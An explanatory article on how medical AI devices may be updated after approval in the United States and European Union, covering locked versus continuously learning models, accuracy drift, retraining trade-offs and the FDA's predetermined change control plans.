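# Updating medical AI after approval in the United States and the European Union

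## How medical AI changes and who approves it

Medical AI is software trained on patients' data, such as X-rays, heart tracings or blood results, to help clinicians detect, measure or predict disease. Most countries treat it as a medical device, so its manufacturer has to show that it is safe and that it works before selling it. Lawmakers wrote device law for products that change less. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* that the older rules assume a manufacturer can prove safety at one moment and that the device will perform the same way afterwards. That assumption fits trained software badly, because the manufacturer can replace the software with a download, and hospitals, scanners and patients change whether or not the manufacturer updates it.

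### Training, tuning and testing a model

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) lists five stages that a radiology product typically goes through: data collection, model design and training, evaluation, approval and deployment. An invented example is software that flags a possible collapsed lung (a pneumothorax) on chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. Its developers collect X-rays from several hospitals, and radiologists mark which ones show a collapsed lung. The developers then split the images into three parts.

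Developers use the training data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into a score. A training program runs an image through the model, compares the score with the radiologists' label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers use the tuning data to make choices that training leaves open, such as which candidate model to keep and how high a score should trigger a flag. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it to measure how well the finished model performs. If they look at the test result, adjust the model and test again on the same images, those images have in effect become tuning data, and the next result will probably overstate the model's performance.

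Suppose the invented product's test set holds 2,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a collapsed lung. If the software flags 184 of those 200, its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) is 92%. If it also flags 162 of the 1,800 X-rays without a collapsed lung, its specificity (the share of those X-rays it correctly leaves unflagged) is 1,638 out of 1,800, or 91%. Both figures apply only to that version of the model and to images like those in the test set. González and colleagues therefore recommend testing both on patients who resemble the training group and on patients from a different institution.

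When a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or begins to see older patients, the images its software receives can stop resembling the test set, and even a good test result becomes less reliable. This is usually called drift. González and colleagues attribute it to changes in equipment, image processing, patient populations and how a disease presents. Drift also occurs outside imaging. Lee and colleagues cite models that estimate the risk of acute kidney injury, whose predicted probabilities drifted away from the real rates even though the models had not been changed.

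### Locked models, periodic retraining and continuous learning

A manufacturer can respond to drift in several ways, or leave the model unchanged. The simplest product is a locked model, whose parameters do not change in use, so the same X-ray gets the same score on any day and in any hospital. IDx-DR, which detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, is an early example. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning*, a 2019 review, lists it as one of two AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had fully approved by then and that clinicians were using, and describes both as locked.

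Under periodic retraining, the developer trains a new version on newer data, tests it and releases it as another locked model. The other product in the 2019 review, Viz.AI's software for spotting signs of stroke on scans, works this way. Only the manufacturer can modify it, at intervals, by training it on new data, and people then verify and validate the result by hand. A product can therefore be both locked and retrained, because the model a hospital is running stays fixed while the manufacturer prepares the next version.

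In continuous learning, a model changes its own parameters from data it processes in use, without a separate release or a person deciding on each change before it affects patients. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023), a recommendation from the German engineering association VDE, gives the hypothetical example of software that looks for a blocked major blood vessel on emergency CT scans of the brain. For its first six months in hospitals, the model would continue learning from images taken with a second manufacturer's scanner. Radiologists would check those images for blocked vessels, and the software's manufacturer would set in advance which images were good enough to learn from and how well the model had to keep performing.

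Koen Cobbaert's 2021 account in *Software as a Medical Device*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, describes cases between locked and continuously learning models. In one, a local copy of a model learns in the background while clinicians use a locked version. If a person decides when the changed copy replaces the locked version, this is periodic retraining carried out at the hospital. Cobbaert also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, control of the device and control of its learning. A doctor may be able to override or stop a continuously learning device and still have no say in what it learns.

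Engineers often call continuous learning "online learning". *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), which proposes a scheme for repeatedly validating diagnostic AI, describes continuous learning as impractical for now. When parameters change constantly, it is hard to tell which version of the product a hospital is using or to show that it still behaves as intended. The scheme instead uses updates at set intervals, each with a version number and its own documentation.

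### How the United States approves a device

In the United States, manufacturers submit their evidence to a federal agency, the FDA, whose staff decide whether the device may go on sale. The agency sorts devices into Classes I, II and III, in order of increasing risk. The class determines which route to market a manufacturer takes, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 overview.

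*Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* (Santra, Kukreja and colleagues, 2024) describes the three main routes to the US market. Many AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. Many have done so without a clinical trial. De Novo classification is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, applies to Class III devices that support or sustain life.

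A De Novo decision creates a new device type, which can open the 510(k) route to later products. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, the FDA created a Class II type in June 2026 for software that uses machine learning to outline or measure structures in radiological images. Makers of comparable software can now cite that type in their 510(k) applications. The developer of the hypothetical collapsed-lung software would first look for a predicate and consider De Novo if there were none.

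Santra and colleagues say the 510(k) process is difficult to apply to AI because it compares a new device with an old one and the FDA designed it for devices whose function does not change. A model that changes after clearance may no longer be the one the FDA compared with the older device. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

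### How the European Union approves a device

The EU has no agency that approves ordinary medical devices the way the FDA does. The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), and a related regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests. According to Prinz and colleagues, the manufacturer demonstrates that its product meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. It then issues a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

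For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by an EU member state) must examine the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation and issue a certificate. Certificates last at most five years, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, but the European Commission has proposed removing that limit. There are several dozen notified bodies, and they work under public rules.

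A notified body's level of scrutiny depends on the device's risk class, which runs from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). For software, the class is set mainly by Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, reproduced on the legal site Lexaris. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Almost any diagnostic program informs a diagnostic decision, so very little software is left for class I. Gleiss Lutz says the rule has been heavily criticised for this reason, and the Johner Institute warns that it could further weaken Europe's capacity for innovation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*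 (2025) would amend the rule but is not yet law.

A large collapsed lung can kill within hours, and a missed flag might delay treatment. Under the wording of Rule 11, the manufacturer of the invented collapsed-lung software therefore could not simply assume that it belongs in class IIa rather than a higher class. The manufacturer would have to explain to its notified body how far doctors rely on the flag and what happens to a patient whose X-ray the software fails to flag. MDCG 2019-11, a document on classifying software published by the European Commission, gives official guidance on such questions.

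The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements to those of device law. If device law requires a notified body to assess an AI product, the Act treats that product as high-risk. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that most AI devices fall into this group, because most are in class IIa or above. Lee and colleagues list the manufacturer's additional duties: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, and proof of accuracy and robustness. The notified body checks these duties during the MDR assessment, so there is no second certification procedure. Unlike the MDR, the AI Act also has a rule on changes planned in advance.

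These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was August 2027, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that the Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Until August 2028, the MDR and IVDR remain the main rules for medical AI, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI after sale, stresses that the AI Act will not replace them after that date either.

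### The claim that the FDA allows learning and the EU does not

People who compare the two systems often conclude that the FDA accepts continuously learning models, while the EU requires models that developers train once and check on a fixed test set. Few publications state the contrast this plainly. Most make only one of the two claims, and the claims rest on different evidence.

The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is the usual evidence that the United States allows continuous learning in medical AI. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a 2025 paper on remote heart monitoring in clinical trials, credits the FDA with developing these plans to enable the "continuous learning benefits" of machine learning. But the same passage advises developers to freeze a model after training until the next planned iteration, which is periodic retraining rather than continuous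 learning. Prinz and colleagues go further; in their reading, the FDA's 2019 discussion paper would open the market to true continuous learning under certain conditions.

The European half has firmer support because some of it comes from the certifiers. Prinz and colleagues, who disagree with the position, quote a questionnaire in which the alliance of German notified bodies states that static AI is certifiable in principle but "dynamic AI", which goes on learning in the field, is not. The alliance reasons that a manufacturer has to verify and validate a system, and can only do that for a defined stage of development. Sidley's *Europe’s Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* (2023), a law firm's briefing, also describes the MDR and IVDR as certifying AI that operates in a fixed state. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026) adds that without explicit rules for self-learning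 algorithms, manufacturers may decide to lock their models. All of these arguments concern a fixed model, and the German alliance's objection does not depend on a fixed test set.

Santra and colleagues draw the sharpest contrast. They describe the FDA's strategy as adaptive and say that, under the EU framework, devices are expected not to change after approval. Lee and colleagues contrast American plans for bounded, pre-authorised changes with a European system that offers only limited pre-authorisation, but they add that the EU framework "is not purely static", since manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale. González and colleagues reject most of the contrast. They see the PCCP and the AI Act as following the same concept, in which a manufacturer documents its planned changes at the outset and can later make them without a new approval. The preference for locked models is also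 not specifically European. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025) finds that the Chinese and Japanese regulators tend to approve locked versions too.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "adaptive", which Lee and colleagues and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* use for both continuous learning and periodic retraining. A regulator that welcomes retrained versions can then appear to welcome models that change themselves. Timing also plays a part, because Prinz and colleagues and Sidley wrote in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act and before the FDA issued its final guidance on PCCPs in December 2024.

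How much of the claim is true depends on what rules each body of law sets for changing a device after approval, and on what kinds of changing model the FDA and the notified bodies have authorised. The answers may differ, because a law can allow continuous learning that no manufacturer has yet used. Secondary accounts are also an unreliable guide to what is on the market. Santra and colleagues present IDx-DR as a product that continually learns after deployment, although the 2019 review describes it as locked. The review is more convincing because it specifies who changes the software and how, while the "updates from real-world experience" that Santra and colleagues mention could equally be new versions released by the manufacturer.

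## Deciding how the model may change after release

Before first applying for approval in either market, a developer has to decide whether its model will stay locked, be retrained periodically or learn continuously. The decision depends on how much accuracy the model is likely to lose if nobody changes it and how much damage a change could do.

FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues write in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) that a locked model may lose accuracy through drift, while one that learns continuously may start to behave in unexpected ways. They see retraining in distinct steps as a potential middle ground, since each step gives a clear point at which to test the model.

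Retraining can still involve very different amounts of work. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three kinds of updating. In "conventional" updating, the developer monitors very little and repairs faults that users report or occasional audits find. In "dynamic" updating, the developer monitors performance constantly but still releases updates one by one. In continuous updating, the developer also constantly collects new data and feeds them back into the model.

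### How a locked model loses accuracy

Some of the best recent measurements come from breast screening, where hospitals use different makes of X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The software gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged any score of 23 or more. At that threshold, it caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% of those on Philips machines. Philips images scored much lower overall, with a median of 3 against 10 for Siemens. According to an iCAD executive, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so the true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The gap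 in scores is much more certain because it appears across thousands of images.

A newer machine from the same manufacturer can be enough to shift an AI's results. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI would have recalled 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic machine for further checks, and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor.

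Sometimes only the software on an imaging machine changes. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is. They trained several models on 1,288 cases and tested them on 385 others, each measured with both the old and the new version of the ultrasound software. They compared the results by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). After the upgrade, one model fell from 0.894 to 0.847, while two others improved, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934. New equipment can improve or worsen a model's performance, so a developer has to test its effect.

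The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, covering 2016 to 2018. The study found strong evidence that models predicting death in hospital got worse over time, as the patient data and the importance of individual variables changed.

Changes in hospital practice can stop a tool from working at all. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms that its own staff developed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, which maps nerve fibres on MRI scans, suddenly went from its usual weekly workload to zero. The description attached to the relevant scans had changed, so the hospital's routing software no longer recognised them. Staff fixed the problem by correcting the routing rules, since retraining the algorithm would not have helped.

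A model's performance is also not certain to decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses an experiment in which 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations got worse over time. It warns that the combinations came from several fields, so the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The paper recommends looking for the cause of a shift first and treating retraining as one option among several.

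### Changing the threshold or the parameters

The simplest repair is often to move the threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so every image keeps the same score. If all scores have drifted upwards but patients with the disease still score higher than patients without it, a new threshold may be enough.

Kelly and colleagues encountered this case when they installed Google's software at 12 screening sites in London in 2023. The software read the mammograms of 9,266 women without influencing their care. At the threshold the team had set with images from 2016, the software was far too sensitive. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The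 AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the software still ranked the mammograms as well as before and the team did not need to retrain it.

Blum and colleagues had less success. They chose a separate threshold for each machine, which reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. Sensitivity on the Philips machines rose from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the other two makes. Part of the remaining gap reflects how their method balanced sensitivity against specificity, since specificity was highest on the Philips images. The results probably also overstate performance somewhat, because the researchers picked the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure it. They conclude that hospitals may have to stop using AI on some machines. The developer could instead change the model's parameters by retraining it on images from those machines.

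### Retraining for a new hospital

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such retraining. They used chest X-rays from three American institutions: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a separate model at each to detect a collapsed lung, the same condition as the invented product, and tested it at the other two. Each model consisted of five networks whose predictions they averaged. They then continued training each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals, and tested it both there and at its original hospital.

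| First trained at | Retrained on images from | AUC at the new hospital, before and after retraining | AUC at the original hospital, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
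| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

All three models did worse at both of the other hospitals than at their own. Wu and colleagues put the largest loss at 0.18, but their results show a slightly larger one for the NIH model at Beth Israel. Retraining helped in every case, by 0.075 on average, though the smallest gain, 0.012, was not statistically significant. At Beth Israel, the retrained NIH model matched one trained there from the start. But every retrained model then did much worse at its original hospital. The average loss there was 0.176, more than twice the average gain at the new hospital, and the largest was 0.268.

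When a model is retrained without any images from the original hospital, nothing in the process preserves what it learned there. Engineers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. The obvious remedy is to retrain on old and new images together, but González and colleagues point out that developers often can't, either because privacy law required them to give up some of the old data or because training from scratch takes too much computing power. A common compromise is to keep a sample of the old images and mix them with the new ones.

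Wu and colleagues did not test that compromise. They updated all the parameters on new images only, so their experiment probably shows forgetting near its worst, and they acknowledge that mixing data or freezing part of the network could change the result. Simulations by Burgon and colleagues fit this interpretation. They retrained a chest X-ray model four times while the mix of patients and X-ray equipment moved gradually from one population to another, with some images carried over at each step. Performance on both old and new images stayed fairly stable. When they froze all but the last layer, the model retained what it had learned before but learned too little from the new images, and its performance slowly declined.

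### One version for everyone or one per hospital

Wu and colleagues conclude from their experiment that regulators should consider letting a developer deploy several models under one product, each retrained for a particular site. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* supports this idea by arguing that accuracy depends on both the model and the hospital using it. It compares this with antibiotic resistance, which hospitals track locally because patterns may differ between them.

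A global update gives every hospital the same new version. The developer has one model to test and document, and a doctor who works at two hospitals gets the same answer for the same image. With site-specific updates, the copies become different from one another, so each needs its own evidence. Testing each copy on 200 confirmed cases of collapsed lung, for example, would require 8,000 cases across 40 hospitals. The experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because Wu and colleagues never trained one model on data from all three hospitals at once. A compromise is to send every hospital the same parameters and set only the threshold locally.

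### How often developers retrain

In the same study, Wu and colleagues counted how often manufacturers had updated the AI devices on the American market. They began with the 521 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices in October 2022 and added 46 later ones, up to July 2023, that named a listed device as their predicate. They treated a new authorisation as an update if its predicate was an earlier AI device from the same manufacturer with the same FDA product code. By this definition, the 567 authorisations covered 416 separate devices.

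Manufacturers had updated 101 of the 416 devices, or about 24%. They reported retraining only six, or 1.4% of the 416, on new data. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new prediction task, such as extending wrist-fracture software to ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices accepted a new kind of input, and manufacturers changed the intended patients for five. The median time between authorisations was 17 months.

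The true number of retrained devices may be higher. FDA summaries give few details, and those for 22 devices mention changes to the model without describing them. The method also misses changes that manufacturers made without a new authorisation. Even so, the count suggests that manufacturers had much more reason to add features they could sell than to refresh an existing model. Wu and colleagues also attribute the low number of retrained devices to the costs of new data, expert labelling and regulatory work.

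These 2024 figures use data from before the FDA issued its final guidance on change plans, and the list has since more than doubled. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts it at over 1,247 devices by mid-2025. At least one manufacturer has since used a change plan to retrain its model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA had authorised its change plan together with the original device, so the update needed no new application. One case is little evidence of how common this has become, and the 1.4% is not a reliable estimate of today's rate.

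### Learning from records the model has influenced

Forgetting is the easiest harm to detect, because the developer can test the new version on old images. Errors in the training data are harder to find, particularly when the model's earlier predictions helped to produce those data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses hypothetical examples to explain two ways a model's predictions can lead to such errors.

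In the first, the model looks wrong because doctors acted on its warnings and prevented cases. Suppose software flags 100 patients as being at high risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and 60 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those cases, so the records show only 20. A model retrained on those records will estimate the risk for such patients at 20% instead of 60%. It will give fewer warnings, and some patients who need early treatment won't get it.

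In the second, the prediction is self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a heart-lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses the machine to patients like this, they die, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. Checking the model's accuracy would not expose the problem. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can keep predicting well after deployment and still harm patients, because its predictions shape their treatment.

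Liley, Emerson and colleagues showed mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that repeated updates of this kind can make predictions worse even while the methods for fitting the model improve. The size of the effect in practice is less certain, and the available numbers come from simulation. Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate hospitals retraining models already in use. A model predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected.

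Software that detects something already visible on an image is less exposed to this problem because its flag can't alter the image, though it can still affect the label. If radiologists see the flag before they write their reports, some will probably agree with a wrong flag or look less carefully at an unflagged image. A developer who takes labels from those reports then trains the next version on the old one's mistakes. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied the general problem outside medicine and found that retraining on data containing a model's own outputs can make the model more useful while amplifying its biases. A developer can reduce the risk by having radiologists label the retraining images without seeing the software's result.

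### Bad data and unfamiliar behaviour

González and colleagues warn that labels taken from free-text radiology reports vary with the author, because radiologists differ widely in how they write them, and they recommend fixed reporting templates. Data from daily use may also carry biases that the original training set did not have. In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately inserts altered images or false labels to make the model fail. Periodic retraining gives the developer time to inspect the data and test the updated model before it affects any patient. Continuous learning relies on automatic checks instead, and a bad batch of data that passes them changes the product immediately.

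Even accurate new data can put some patients at a disadvantage. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated updates to a model that ranks emergency patients by their risk of admission to hospital. The old model used triage information and vital signs, and the update added blood tests and other laboratory results, which only some patients had. The researchers examined the fifth of patients with the highest scores, a group that a doctor's alert list might show. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, 18.8% were on this list after ordinary retraining without the new data, but only 4.2% were on it after the update, although the update caught more admitted patients overall. At a second hospital the figures were 22.6% and 4.9%. Untested patients lost their places to tested patients whose scores had risen. A developer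 who looked only at overall accuracy would have released the update as an improvement. Setting separate thresholds for tested and untested patients reversed most or all of the loss with almost no downside.

Clinicians also have to adjust, because they learn from experience when to trust a tool, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses from the tool. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor usually can't tell why it changed, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity". Experiments he cites found that teams of people and software performed sharply worse just after an update and recovered as users got used to the new version. With periodic retraining, a manufacturer can at least announce the date of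 an update and describe what changed, but a continuously learning model has no such date.

### Changes made by a supplier

The manufacturer may not choose every change to a product built on another company's general language model. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey medical "agents", programs that use such a model to interpret images, call up other software and draft reports. They write that agents that improve themselves through use remain an aspiration, and that no current system is fully autonomous. But an agent can change without learning. If the manufacturer reaches the language model over the internet, the supplier may replace or withdraw the version in use, and the medical product will then behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

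A manufacturer that builds on another company's model can avoid unplanned changes by running its own copy of a model whose parameters are public, such as Google's MedGemma. Otherwise it needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version and enough notice to test the next one. If the supplier eventually retires the old version, the contract only postpones the problem, because the manufacturer must then change its product on the supplier's schedule. This concern is based on how such products work, and not yet on measured harm to patients.

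### The invented product and its three changes

The hypothetical collapsed-lung software is for X-rays of adults, and radiologists still read every image, whether or not the software flags it. The developer trained its own model on X-rays from two makes of machine and uses no outside language model. The model is locked, and every hospital runs the same version. The developer wants to be able to make three changes after release.

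The first is to retrain the model twice a year on recent X-rays from the hospitals that use it, mixed with older ones to limit forgetting. The software's purpose and inputs would stay the same, and all hospitals would receive the new version. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out a protocol with a similar schedule for a laboratory model that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Its developers retrain the model every six months, or sooner if monitoring raises an alert, and release the new version only if its AUC on recent data is at least as high as the current model's.

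The second change is support for an X-ray machine from a third manufacturer. The developer would first run the existing model on images from that machine. If the model still ranked patients well, a separate threshold for the machine might be enough. If not, the developer would add images from the machine to the training data. Wu and colleagues list a real precedent for this kind of change. Version 2.1 of ProFound AI, the mammography software that Blum and colleagues later tested, added support for Siemens machines.

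The third is to extend the product from adults to children, which is the biggest change because it alters whom the software is for. Children's chests are smaller and look different on an X-ray, so a test set of adults can't show how many collapsed lungs the software would miss in children. The developer would need children's X-rays for both training and testing. EnsoSleep, a real device that analyses sleep studies, was at first only for patients aged 18 or over, and its manufacturer obtained a new FDA authorisation to include children.

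## Getting planned changes authorised in advance by the FDA

For some changes to an approved device, a manufacturer in the United States only has to record the change in its own files. For others, it has to submit a new application and wait for the FDA's decision before releasing the change. It doesn't need that new application if the FDA has already reviewed the change as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

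### Which changes need a new application

FDA's 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, describes the default rules for changing a device. The manufacturer of a device cleared through the 510(k) process needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the device's intended use. The rule for PMA devices is stricter. Any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly, requires a supplement to the approval unless an exception applies.

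Manufacturers first judge for themselves whether a change needs an application, using separate FDA guidance on device changes, which includes a document on software. If a manufacturer decides that no application is needed, it documents the change in its quality system, the procedures it uses to design, produce and check its products. Holders of a PMA also report such changes to the FDA periodically.

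For the invented collapsed-lung software, a new font in the settings menu would probably need only an internal record. But retraining changes which X-rays the software flags, and a bad version could miss collapsed lungs that the old one caught. Supporting a new make of X-ray machine carries a similar risk, and extending the software to children changes who it is for. Without a plan, the developer would probably need a new 510(k) for each of these three changes, and retraining twice a year would mean two applications a year. That is much more frequent than Wu and colleagues found, as the typical gap between authorisations was well over a year.

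### From the 2019 discussion paper to the 2025 reissue

The FDA introduced the PCCP in an April 2019 discussion paper on changes to medical software that uses machine learning. The agency proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in the original application, and it asked the public 18 questions about the scheme. Public meetings followed, including a 2020 workshop on AI in radiology. In a January 2021 action plan, the agency committed to developing the scheme further. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the FDA pursued the scheme because software that changes repeatedly does not fit neatly into the agency's older rules on device modifications.

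In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, giving the FDA explicit authority to let companies make agreed changes without a new application. The agency had already allowed some companies to do this, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. Under section 515C, a manufacturer needs no PMA supplement or new 510(k) for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. The section applies to all devices, with or without AI, as officials explained in a webinar on the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

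Section 515C covers PMA and 510(k) devices. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on another section of the Act and expects to write requirements for the plan into the special controls, the rules that apply to every device of the new type.

Section 515C also limits what other manufacturers can use as a predicate. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical product has retrained it four times under a plan, and a rival wants to get its own software cleared by comparing it with that product. The rival has to use the version that the FDA originally cleared, because FDA staff have not examined the later ones. If the developer later obtains a new 510(k) for a device that includes those updates, that device can serve as a predicate too.

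The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for machine-learning devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes the two as largely consistent. The final version covers all AI devices and lists the types of application that can include a plan. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that it also adds a section on keeping track of versions.

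The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The reissue appears to have changed nothing of substance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, presented it to clients as newly issued final guidance, but the contents they list match the December 2024 text. The agency's summary of the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part plan and the same three routes to market. The only change that The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported is that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text took its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order and cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It also pointed manufacturers to the Blueprint's list of patient characteristics,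 such as disability, to consider when collecting data. Of these references, only that list had much bearing on a developer's work.

Since then the FDA has worked mainly on related subjects. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists a PCCP guidance among the documents the FDA's device centre meant to finalise in 2026. This was presumably the August 2024 draft for all kinds of devices, since the AI version was already final. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The paper contains questions rather than rules, but it covers monitoring after sale and devices built on general-purpose models, so it could eventually affect manufacturers whose suppliers change the underlying model. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that international regulators finalised their own document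 on PCCPs in the same month.

Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has also proposed that Congress pass legislation creating separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Those rules would not cover a commercial product like the invented software.

### Describing the planned changes

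A plan is optional, and a manufacturer can always submit a new application instead. If it wants a plan, it includes one in its application for the device, as a separate section with a title and version number. The plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the model as new data become available" would be too vague, because nobody could specify in advance how to test whether it had worked. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to release updates and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is open to site-specific versions, which Wu and colleagues favoured, if the manufacturer explains which local conditions require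 them.

Three types of change may be suitable. One is retraining on new data of the same kind, from the same patient population, to improve performance. Another is changing the inputs, such as by supporting a different make of scanner or, within limits, adding a new item of data such as the patient's age. The third is improving the device for a particular group within the population it already covers, once the manufacturer has enough data on that group.

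The guidance contains six hypothetical devices, each with changes that its plan would cover and changes that would need a new application.

| Hypothetical device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitoring software | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
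| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, released only at the sites concerned | The same type of change, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Retraining that improves both sensitivity and specificity | A new claim of better performance in some children |
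| Feeding-tube software for chest X-rays | Retraining for higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection of lesions | A new patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

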